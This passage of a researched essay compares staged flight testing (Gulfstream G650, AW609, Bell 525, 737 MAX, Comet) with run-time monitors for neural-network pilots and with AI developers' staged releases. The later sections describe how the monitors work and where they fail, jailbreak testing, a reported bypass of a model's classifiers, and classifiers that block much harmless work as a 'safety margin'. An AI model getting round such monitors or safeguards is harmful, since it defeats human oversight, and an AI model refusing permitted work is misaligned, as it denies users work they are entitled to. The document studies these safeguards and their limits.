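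All 11 completed take-offs that day overshot their target speeds by 4 to 12 knots, although the test plan allowed an error of 2 knots. The team responded by having the pilots pause for less and less time at the planned nose angle of 9°, and nobody formally asked whether the target speeds were wrong. The lead engineer had told the crew to abandon a take-off if the nose reached 11°, but the test cards omitted this limit, and Gulfstream's pilots and engineers disagreed about when such limits applied. On the tenth run, the nose reached 11° half a second after lift-off. An engineer on the ground remarked that it was a little high, the pilot explained why, and they carried on. No engineer on the ground was assigned to watch the angle and stop the test.

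The G650 team got two predictions wrong, explained away two warnings and had an abort limit that nobody enforced. It is harder to say whether the steps were too large, because the crew was adjusting its technique by feel and had no measured step to compare with the remaining margin.

Gulfstream was in a hurry because it would have to meet newer safety rules if it did not obtain a type certificate by 28 September 2011. On 31 March, two days before the crash, the FAA's Atlanta office told the company that the pace in its schedule had "proven to be unrealistic". The lead engineer was planning the tests, running them and writing up the results. He finished a draft report on the aircraft's lowest lift-off speeds, which could have exposed the bad target, about a week before the crash, but the group that had set the target did not review the report until a month afterwards. Gulfstream denied that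 schedule pressure had contributed to the crash, but conceded that its ambitious schedule might have made people reluctant to challenge assumptions. That concession undermines the denial, because such reluctance is one of the main ways pressure causes accidents.

Gulfstream suspended these take-off tests until December 2011. It raised the take-off speeds, increased thrust by 5 per cent to help keep the 6,000-foot promise, and adjusted the stall warning for height above the ground. Engineers at the test site now compare the aircraft's behaviour with a simulation during tests, and stop if they can't explain a difference. The company appointed a safety officer who reports to its president, and now stations fire crews at high-risk tests. The NTSB asked the FAA to warn other manufacturers about early stalls near the ground, and asked the Flight Test Safety Committee, an industry body, to write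 guidance on running test programmes. The G650 received its type certificate in September 2012, less than a year after the deadline.

### The AW609 and the Bell 525

On 30 October 2015 an AW609 broke up during a high-speed dive in northern Italy, killing both pilots. The AW609 is a tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and swivels its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. ANSV, Italy's air safety investigator, reports in *Accident occurred to the AgustaWestland AW609 aircraft registration marks N609AG* that the programme had flown more than 1,300 test hours since 2003 and covered over 100 test conditions at dive speed.

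But in August 2013 the prototype that crashed began flying with a tapered rear fuselage and a smaller tail fin. The manufacturer checked the new shape with computer simulations and flight tests, but did not repeat the wind-tunnel tests that Bell had done on the original shape in 1997.

Vertical, a helicopter magazine, reported that the aircraft had previously reached 285 knots in its new shape and that the final dive took it to 293, a seemingly cautious increase of less than 3 per cent. During that dive, the aircraft began to swing and roll from side to side until its rotors struck the wings. Both prototypes had shown milder versions of this motion before, and the manufacturer had judged it slight and self-damping. The simulator used to develop the flight controls could not reproduce the accident even afterwards, so the engineers had no model they could have used to judge whether 8 knots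 was a small step.

In July 2014 the same prototype had exceeded its 2.5 g limit in a tight turn. The right wing stalled and a rotor lightly touched it. The manufacturer responded by narrowing the permitted envelope, giving the crew and the control room a new reading to watch, and setting a value at which they had to stop the manoeuvre. These changes suited the tight turn but did not prevent the oscillation 15 months later. World of Aviation reported that the investigators named the flight-control software and the simulator as contributing factors. According to the aviation blog Grams Luftfartsblogg (2017), the investigators also asked the FAA and EASA to ensure a review of the aircraft's high-speed aerodynamics, with wind-tunnel tests if necessary.

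In the Bell 525 crash, the crew was raising airspeed in steps while another quantity drifted into an untested range. The helicopter broke up in Texas on 6 July 2016, killing both pilots. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the crew was simulating the loss of an engine at each step, and the last planned test was at 185 knots.

When a helicopter loses power, its rotor slows, and the pilot lowers a lever called the collective to flatten the blades and let the rotor speed up again. This recovery took 3.4 seconds at 102 knots and 13 seconds at 175 knots. Other Bell test pilots thought the crew was handling the lever more gently at higher speeds to avoid damaging the rotor or transmission. At 185 knots the crew stopped lowering it too early, and the rotor stayed at about 92 per cent of its normal speed. Bell had never tested continuous flight between 90 and 100 per cent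 with an engine out, yet the cockpit display marked that range in green, following the colours used on another model.

At that rotor speed, neighbouring blades began to swing together and apart like scissors, shaking the helicopter about six times a second. The shaking moved the pilot's arm, which moved the collective, which changed the angle of the blades in time with the vibration. On average the lever moved 0.2 inches for every g of shaking at the seat. If each inch of lever movement produced $G$ g of shaking, one trip round this loop would multiply the vibration by $0.2G$. If the movements were in step, the loop would feed itself when

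$$0.2\,G > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad G > 5\ \text{g per inch}$$

The real helicopter also had a second feedback loop, in which a system designed to steady it against gusts responded to the vibration with corrections that made the shaking worse.

The shaking reached about 3 g, and the pilots probably could not read their instruments. The warning tone for low rotor speed also signalled at least 21 other problems. The rotor slowed to about 80 per cent, and its blades cut through the tail roughly 21 seconds after the test began.

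Bell had foreseen that shaking might make a pilot move the controls. It had tested the cyclic stick on a shaking table and added software filters to reduce the effect. It did neither for the other main control, the collective, although no earlier helicopter had a side-stick collective. Bell had also removed a safeguard that would have automatically ended the simulated engine failure when rotor speed fell below 90 per cent, because it would have interrupted the tests. It considered a lower threshold unnecessary in a "highly controlled test environment".

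The test programme stopped for about a year, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Adverse Feedback Loops In Bell Crash*. Bell added a filter to the collective, changed the filters in the steadying system and used a shaking table to test pilots holding the new lever. It also planned to restore an automatic exit, add a separate warning tone for low rotor speed and fly tests at 95 to 100 per cent rotor speed with an engine out.

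### The Boeing 737 MAX

Nobody died in flight tests of the Boeing 737 MAX, but 346 people died in two later crashes, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. In both, one faulty sensor gave too high a reading for the angle of attack, and a flight-control function that Boeing had expanded during testing then pushed the nose down.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. At high angles of attack, the engines produced extra lift, which made the control column feel lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Certification rules require the opposite: pilots must have to pull harder as a stall approaches. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The first version activated only in tight, high-speed manoeuvres,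 when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6°.

In 2016 test pilots found similar handling problems near the stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the load-factor condition because a slow stall can happen in level flight. It also raised the maximum tail movement to 2.5° per activation. The larger angle made aerodynamic sense because the force on the tail depends on the square of airspeed. At half the speed, the tail must move four times as far to produce the same force, or 2.4° instead of 0.6°.

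A false activation also became more dangerous. MCAS moved the tail at about 0.27° a second, so the original version stopped moving it after about 2 seconds and the new one after about 9. A pilot who took 10 seconds to react would have faced four times as much unwanted movement with the new version. If the pilot corrected it and the faulty sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS could activate again 5 seconds later, because the 2.5° limit applied to each activation, not to the total.

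Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test of the original version, it had found that a false activation could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, according to the US House of Representatives' transportation committee (2020). The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the unwanted tail movement but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off a shaking control column and conflicting speed and altitude warnings, so the pilots had to find the problem among several alarms.

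The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had gained authority, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements said they had not known. The FAA had also agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

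An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the documents Boeing gave the FAA had not assessed MCAS as a complete, integrated function. Indonesia's investigators of the Lion Air crash criticised the reliance on one sensor and the assumptions about pilots, and also found mistakes in maintenance and in the crew's handling of the emergency. The House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as weak FAA oversight. On these findings, the accidents happened mainly because MCAS was assessed too narrowly. Boeing had flown it at low speed and liked how it handled, but had not adequately tested what the wider version would do when its sensor gave a false reading.

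The FAA also underestimated the warning from the first crash. It told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the tail's electric motor, but allowed the aircraft to keep flying. In December 2018, three months before the second crash, its analysts estimated that without a software fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet.

Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the FAA cleared it to fly again after 20 months. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, normally activates only once for each high-angle event, and cannot move the tail so far that pilots can't counteract it by pulling on the column. Pilots must train for its failures in a simulator. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems that can act without a pilot's command, and about later changes to them. A manufacturer can therefore no longer widen what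 such a system can do while relying on the approval of an earlier, weaker version.

### The de Havilland Comet

De Havilland thoroughly tested the cabin of the Comet, the first jet airliner, but used a misleading specimen. The test cabin survived about 16,000 pressurisations. Two Comets broke up in flight near Italy in January and April 1954, after about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights, killing 56 people.

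Before that fatigue test, engineers had used the same cabin for a strength test and pumped it to twice its working pressure. This permanently stretched the metal where stress was greatest, around the corners of the openings. When they released the pressure, the surrounding metal sprang back and squeezed the stretched parts. To use invented numbers, if each flight would normally take the metal from 0 to 300 units of tension, a squeeze of 100 units would change that range to −100 to 200. Cracks grow much more slowly at the lower tension, so the strength test had accidentally made the cabin last longer in the fatigue test. Production cabins were also pressure-tested, but at a lower pressure that gave them much less protection.

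After the first crash, the operator grounded its Comets and made dozens of modifications without knowing the cause. Flights resumed in March, and the second aircraft broke up about two weeks later. Investigators then put a whole Comet in a water tank and repeatedly pressurised its cabin. The cabin failed after the equivalent of just over 3,000 flights, including those the aircraft had made in service.

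The original test ran many cycles, but on a cabin that differed from the ones passengers would fly in. Manufacturers learned to use separate specimens for strength and fatigue tests, or at least not to overload the fatigue specimen first. They also began to design structures in which a crack in one part would not destroy the whole aircraft. De Havilland gave the later Comet 4 a thicker skin and redesigned windows.

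### The first flights of home-built aircraft

The NTSB's 2012 study, *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft*, reported that amateur-built aircraft made up nearly 10 per cent of the US fleet in general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines. But in 2011 they had about 15 per cent of the fleet's accidents and 21 per cent of its fatal ones. Their accidents were much more likely than those of similar factory-built aircraft to happen early in the aircraft's life.

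This supports keeping passengers off the first flights, but the study also found that accidents clustered soon after a home-built aircraft changed hands. Of the 224 accidents it examined from 2011, 14 (6 per cent) happened on a new owner's first flight in a used aircraft. Those aircraft had normally finished their test period years earlier, so untested limits are unlikely to explain the cluster. The pilots were new to the aircraft, and the previous owner's testing could not give them experience flying it.

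Engine failures and loss of control were the most common causes, while structural failures were rare. The NTSB recommended better fuel-system tests, written flight-test plans and an extra pilot on some early flights. Builders had to fly alone during the test period until 2014, when the FAA began to allow a qualified second pilot. This puts a second person at risk in the hope of making an accident less likely.

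### Does the method survive these accidents?

The three test crashes killed eight people, all crew, while the Comet and 737 MAX crashes killed 402, most of them passengers. Defenders of flight testing can fairly argue that someone has to discover what a new aircraft does, and that it is better for a small crew to take that risk than a full cabin. The G650 carried no customers until Gulfstream had corrected its speeds and stall warning. If the company had trusted its calculations and put the aircraft straight into service, the same stall would have happened on airport runways with up to 19 passengers aboard.

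This defence covers only faults that testing can reveal, in the version of the aircraft that passengers will board. It fails for the Comet, whose test cabin was unusually resistant to fatigue, and for the 737 MAX, whose software changed after Boeing first analysed its dangers. People on the ground can also be at risk. The AW609's wreckage fell along a strip about 2 kilometres long that included residential areas, and nobody there was hurt, partly by luck.

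Another defence is that the method was sound but people didn't follow it. This is a fair criticism of Gulfstream. The US Naval Test Pilot School tells crews to stop after an unexpected result until someone has explained it, and the G650 team did not do this properly. But the same defence could be made after almost any accident, because investigators can usually find a missed warning afterwards. The AW609 accident is harder to explain this way, because its crew took a small step after years of testing and the earlier oscillations had died away by themselves. Small steps protect a crew only if the aircraft gives a recognisable warning before it becomes uncontrollable.

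An outside observer may make people take warnings more seriously. Gulfstream thoroughly analysed similar rolls on two earlier models, which happened during official certification tests. The FAA had no formal oversight of the stage of testing in which the G650 rolls happened, and Gulfstream's chief test pilot thought the agency's involvement might explain why the company analysed the earlier rolls more thoroughly. But the company might have investigated those anyway, because one aircraft had struck the runway with its wingtip and the other had landed hard, while the G650 rolls left no damage.

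Even well-documented lessons may not reach the next crew. *Lessons Learned* (Jones, 2020) includes an account of high-speed F-15 tests by two US Air Force test pilots, Tucker Hamilton and Chris Taylor. In 2002 a pilot died when part of his F-15's tail came apart near 800 knots. In 2013 Hamilton flew nearly the same series of tests. His team had studied the 2002 accident and so separated two risky manoeuvres, but they did not know about earlier studies of such tests. Reports from 1993, 2006 and 2013 contained nearly the same recommendations.

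Hamilton and Taylor also questioned whether crews needed to explore those speeds at all. In a survey of 43 F-15C pilots, only three had flown above Mach 1.8 outside maintenance check flights. If no one will use part of the envelope, a manufacturer or air force can set a lower limit and spare the test crew the risk. Airliners have less room to do this because they need a margin for upsets.

The argument that test crews accept the risk also depends on what they have been told. Gulfstream classed the take-off tests at Roswell as high-risk and gave the crew a written hazard analysis. The analysis rated the chance of leaving the runway or hitting the ground as low, and did not list a stall at low altitude or an uncommanded roll.

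## How is an aircraft flown by machine-learned software tested at wider limits?

Gulfstream's engineers missed a hazard in a wing they had designed themselves. Software that has learned to fly by trial and error is harder to predict than a wing, because no engineer wrote the rules it follows. US Air Force testers have therefore assumed that such software might do anything at any moment, and have tried to set limits that hold whatever it does.

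In July 2023 neural networks flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, for the first time. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers learned in training. These networks, or agents, had trained by reinforcement learning, in which a computer tries actions in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn rewards. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*, the three-hour flight followed millions of hours in simulation, flights on a crewed test aircraft and ground tests with the XQ-58A's own hardware.

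### Three layers around the agent

The agent steered by commanding load, roll rate and throttle. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, by Bowers of the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron and Thomas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes how the squadron protected the flight.

| Layer | To keep the agent inside the limits | If it went outside them |
|---|---|---|
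| Aircraft | Command limiters cut each command to a permitted range | The aircraft disabled the agent when speed or altitude passed a limit |
| Agent | Training in simulation taught it to stay inside | The agent disabled itself |
| Test procedures | The team discussed possible unsafe behaviour before the flight | The remote pilot switched the agent off at a set abort limit, or at any other time |

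After a cut-off, simple automation levelled the wings and nose, held the speed and handed control to the remote pilot. The aircraft and the agents came from separate programmes, so a mistake in an agent's training was unlikely to also appear in the aircraft's limiters.

The team checked these layers with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), in which analysts examine each command in a system to find when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it or stop it too soon. Thomas illustrates the method with an uncrewed aircraft that is low on fuel and breaks off its landing because its software has inferred a strong crosswind from measurements made higher up. The remote operator has heard that the wind on the ground is fine, so he expects the aircraft to land and does not order it to. The aircraft may then run out of fuel even though no component has failed.

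The analysis took 11 days over three sessions, and it found three gaps.

The command limiters checked each command separately, so they could not stop a dangerous combination of permitted ones. Suppose an agent rolls to 60 degrees of bank, which is fine in a 2 g turn, and then commands 1 g, which is normal in level flight. Lift now supports only half the aircraft's weight, so the aircraft drops about 60 metres in the first five seconds. The limiters also did not account for earlier commands, so an agent could rock the aircraft harder and harder from side to side while each command stayed within its range.

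The second gap was that nobody could easily change the speeds and altitudes that triggered the automatic cut-off, so the team could not check that it worked without flying up to the real limits. With adjustable limits, a crew can test the cut-off by diving toward a pretend floor set thousands of feet above the real one.

The remote pilot also had no direct sign of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the mode could be on when the agent was not in control. A pilot who misread the display might leave a descent uncorrected while waiting for the agent to act.

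Bowers and Thomas recommended movable limits, an unambiguous indicator for the pilot and a mechanism that blocks unsafe manoeuvres. By then the aircraft's design was fixed, so the team had to patch some of the gaps. Bowers and Thomas therefore advise doing the analysis during design. They judged the three layers "effective but imperfect". Tucker Hamilton, one of the F-15 test pilots and by 2023 the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the mission had "proved out" the framework. Bowers and Thomas's more guarded verdict is better, because even if nothing went wrong in those three hours, the $3/n$ rule would only put an upper bound of one an hour on the failure rate.

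### A smaller envelope inside the F-16's

The crewed aircraft that helped prepare those agents was the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of aircraft from a Cessna to a Boeing 747. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes how the X-62A's computers confine experiments to a small envelope inside the F-16's full one. If an agent crosses the inner boundary, safety trips switch it off and restore the normal F-16 controls, which leaves a safety pilot room to recover. The pilot can also take over before the trips activate.

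This reverses the usual arrangement in flight testing, since the aircraft is well understood and the new software flying it is allowed less of the envelope than a human pilot.

Prince's *The AI Test Force* quotes James Valpiani, who then ran the US Air Force Test Pilot School, as saying the aircraft and crew "are never really at risk". That seems too strong for a dogfight, because two aircraft can collide while both are within their speed, altitude and load limits.

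In Have Remy, a 2025 project, students at the school worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that dodge missiles. The company trained dozens of agents, and the best moved up from simple simulations to detailed ones. Aerospace America describes the final half a dozen flights, in which the crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The agent manoeuvred against a simulated missile until it escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took back the controls and set up the next run.

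The agents mostly flew as they had in simulation, but once an agent turned left in a way no fighter pilot would. It banked right and pushed the nose down, so the crew floated out of their seats. An ordinary test team would have stopped until someone had explained the maneuver. This team had come partly to see such surprises, and the inner envelope limited how extreme they could be.

Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and says engineers could reproduce odd behaviour in simulation and send a corrected agent to the aircraft within hours. A manufacturer testing a frozen configuration could not make such changes. Quick changes are reasonable when safety depends on the trips and the pilot, but they leave little evidence about any one agent. If five agents had each flown 20 of 100 runs without breaking a limit, the 95 per cent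 upper confidence bound on each agent's chance of breaking one would still be 14 per cent per run.

### What the Air Force widened, and in what order

Hardly any of these programmes raised a speed or load limit. They made the agents' situation less artificial instead:

| Date | Aircraft | What the agent did | What was simulated or simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | X-62A | Fought mock dogfights against a piloted F-16 | It received "perfect" information |
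| Autumn 2025 | X-62A | Evaded missiles | The missiles |
| April 2026 | X-62A | Intercepted a real T-38 jet | Little in the sensing: the agent used a live infrared sensor |
| July 2026 | Modified F-16 | Flew the aircraft between take-off and landing | The task was only basic flight |

The April tests, named HAVE HEAT, produced 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026).

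The July flight began the airborne part of AI Reinforcements, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme uses six ordinary F-16s with an added kit that lets an agent fly them. The U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* describes ground tests and simulation from 2024, then flights in June 2026 to check that the modified aircraft was safe, and only then flights with an agent. Because no agent flew the aircraft in June, the team could have ruled it out as the cause of any problem on those flights.

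A test pilot took off, used a switch to give the agent control, watched it fly, and took control back to land. A pilot who can start and stop particular algorithms will always be aboard, according to The Aviationist's *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (2026), and the added hardware is meant to keep the agent inside the flight envelope.

Valpiani, by then the programme's manager, told Aerospace America that the programme would move from basic flight to dogfights, then to one-against-one combat at growing distances, first within visual range and later beyond it. Two-against-two combat would come next, and finally four-against-four. The agents would also face jamming at some point. In September 2026 Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights within visual range as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next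 step.

Valpiani also said that all earlier research had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences. But HAVE HEAT had used a live sensor three months earlier, though the Air Force did not announce it until August. The new flights still go further, because the agents get the same sensors and radios as the rest of the fleet and have to work with the same incomplete information.

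The planned order follows the training of human pilots, who may need one or two years to become proficient at four against four. Starting with one aircraft is sensible because a second adds the risk of hitting a wingman. It is less certain that the same steps are hard for software. A program might coordinate four aircraft easily but fail on a blurred radar picture that a person would interpret correctly. Engineers also cannot calculate beforehand how much performance should fall from one stage to the next, the way they can calculate the change in damping between two speeds.

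### Run-time assurance

The X-62A's safety trips are a basic form of run-time assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complicated controller and takes over when the aircraft approaches a limit. Engineers can check the monitor thoroughly, and it only needs data on where the aircraft is and where it is going, not on how the neural network works. This is attractive because proving an autonomous controller safe by traditional means could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing, according to an estimate cited by Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues.

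A monitor that checked only altitude would often act too late. An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second needs about 600 metres of altitude to pull out at 4 g. If it is 600 metres above its floor, it must pull up immediately, even though that height would be safe in level flight.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, dealt with this by having the monitor look ahead. It repeatedly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. If $h(t)$ is the predicted distance from the nearest limit $t$ seconds into the manoeuvre, the smallest margin over the next $T$ seconds is

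$$m = \min_{0\le t\le T} h(t)$$

The monitor also checks that the manoeuvre would end in a safe state. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,m)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how abruptly the backup takes over. With an illustrative value of 0.5, the backup supplies less than 1 per cent of the command at a margin of 10 units, 14 per cent at 4, 61 per cent at 1 and all of it at zero.

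The team tested this on the X-62A in September 2024, with a human pilot who deliberately tried to break the limits. The five flights covered 14 test points of increasing difficulty. The first limited the load to between 0.2 and 4 g, which needed only a cap on the command. The next kept the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, and another kept it behind a virtual wall. Then the team combined the limits. The floor was far above the ground, so the crew could safely dive at it, which the XQ-58A's fixed limits had not allowed.

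The system kept the aircraft from crossing the altitude limits and the wall. The load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real controls respond in more complicated ways than the model assumed. When the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the system. The mathematical guarantee applies to a model that treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind, so the flights were needed to show that this simplification was good enough.

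The pilot in those tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related monitor on a neural network, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (2026) reports that in April 2026, alongside HAVE HEAT, a programme called HAVE HOLIDAYS flew an agent from an outside supplier and tested rules for keeping autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

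### Staged testing for spacecraft

A satellite has no safety pilot, so its operators depend even more on what they learn before launch. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, October 2026) describes a "trust gap" in which operators don't trust AI systems that have had little testing, so they don't test them much.

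Their approach is to make the tests more realistic one step at a time. The software first controls a simple simulated spacecraft and then a detailed one. Next it runs on the actual flight processor, still connected to a simulation, and after that with real control hardware attached. Robots can then imitate the spacecraft's motion in a laboratory before the final stage in orbit. At every stage, the software's decisions must affect what happens next. Replaying recorded data would show that the program runs, but not where a series of its decisions leads.

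In orbit, two safeguards work together. A watchdog uses activity inside the neural network to estimate whether performance is about to fall, and run-time assurance enforces the hard limits. Run-time assurance also saves scarce test time because it can correct a command without ending the run.

The team tried the sequence on a small satellite whose neural network had to point a sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests on the flight processor and eight with control hardware. The processor tests showed that the network sent commands too often for the satellite to settle between them. They also exposed an error in how the software calculated its pointing commands.

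The flight closely matched the ground tests, which the team reran afterwards from the satellite's actual starting position. About 1,250 seconds in, the sensor was pointing more than 30 degrees off target, and the watchdog's forecast had begun to fall some six minutes earlier. The network had turned the sensor away to avoid the Sun, so the watchdog predicted a conflict between two goals, not a malfunction. That is useful, but it is weaker evidence than catching a malfunction would have been. The team left the results of the run-time assurance for later work, and the framework does not cover software that keeps learning in orbit.

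### Why an aircraft is an easier case than general-purpose AI

Sensors measure an aircraft's speed, altitude, load and position many times a second. Engineers can set a limit for each, and a computer can enforce it without judging what the agent was trying to do. A general-purpose AI model may do harm through the meaning of a message or a file, which no instrument measures.

The test aircraft also had a safe fallback: a pilot, the ordinary F-16 controls or a level turn. Engineers understood all of these before an agent flew. One operator chose the agent, the task and the airspace, and could end the test with a switch.

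Some of this will get harder as the F-16 flights add aircraft. Levelling the wings is a good response to trouble in an empty sky, but among eight fighters it could put an aircraft in another's path. A monitor would then have to predict what the other seven will do, including those flown by other agents.

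## How do AI developers widen autonomy and access in stages?

In 2019 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, keeping the largest until last because it feared misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, still release their strongest systems in stages. The stages now differ in who may use a model, which requests it refuses and, for agents, how much the agent may do before a person looks at the result.

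OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that a developer can never test a model under exactly the conditions in which it will be used, and that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". After testing, the developer should therefore let a limited group use the model, monitor what it does, and keep the means to intervene, pause or withdraw it. The developer then turns each failure into a new test or safeguard before giving more people access.

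Test crews fly partly for the same reason, because calculations miss things. But this approach works only if somebody notices a failure while it is still small and the developer can undo the release. OpenAI and Anthropic can switch off a model that customers reach over the internet. They couldn't withdraw a model once people had downloaded its files, which OpenAI eventually let people do with GPT-2.

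### Two sequences of widening access

These were the main steps for the two companies' strongest models in 2026:

| Date | Model | Who could use it | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | 11 partners and over 40 other organisations | The whole model, from everyone else |
| 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations | The same |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | The general public | Answers on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry |
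| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | The existing Mythos partners | The version with fewer safeguards, from everyone else |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | A small group of trusted partners | The whole model, from everyone else |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, then paying users | The most advanced cybersecurity functions |
| 28 September (reported) | GPT-6.1 Astra | No customers | The whole model |

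### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic's model Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Criminals could use such a model as easily as defenders, so Anthropic gave it only to organisations that build or maintain important software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits for their defensive work.

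Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It wanted to make models of this class available to everyone eventually, but first it needed safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards on a less capable Claude Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

*Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the next step, in which Anthropic added organisations from more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for general access.

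A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and called its safeguards robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. The earlier post had called for safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable's are strong largely because they also block a lot of harmless work.

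According to Anthropic's launch post, separate AI systems called classifiers check each exchange for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but it covered most questions about biology and chemistry. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned a version for a few biology researchers that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. It could thus open one subject at a time to the people who needed it. Business customers had to let Anthropic keep their traffic for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

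The main evidence for the release came from people trying to break the safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports thousands of hours of testing before launch by the company, two governments and private testers. This included a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short trial.

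After 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about one per 333 hours of effort. That result is compatible with up to 30 successes if equally skilled attackers spend 10,000 hours trying after the release. Anthropic expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to make finding one take so much time and so many resources that it can detect and stop the attacker before the method spreads.

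AI developers sometimes widen access in stages because they are short of computing capacity, so a gradual rollout is not always a sign of caution about safety. At launch, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks at no extra cost, and then to charge subscribers by usage until it had enough capacity.

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because of a US export-control order. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Access then returned in steps. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let over 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

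Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming more often. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless as a "safety margin", so that a user who slips slightly past the classifier reaches only harmless or borderline material. This margin resembles the gap between an airliner's operating speed and its dive speed, except that nobody can measure how wide Anthropic's margin is.

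In the company's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same flaws that Fable had identified in the Amazon report. If those results are right, the bypass exposed nothing new, but it still showed that one outside team could find a gap within days of launch, even after thousands of hours of prelaunch testing.

On 6 October Anthropic moved to a system with three tiers of access that security professionals can apply for. It placed the original partners in a tier called Specialized Access. Anthropic will add new models to the same programme, so it no longer has to assemble a new group of partners for each one.

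### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs. In cybersecurity, the level above "High" is "Critical". OpenAI explained in August that a model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

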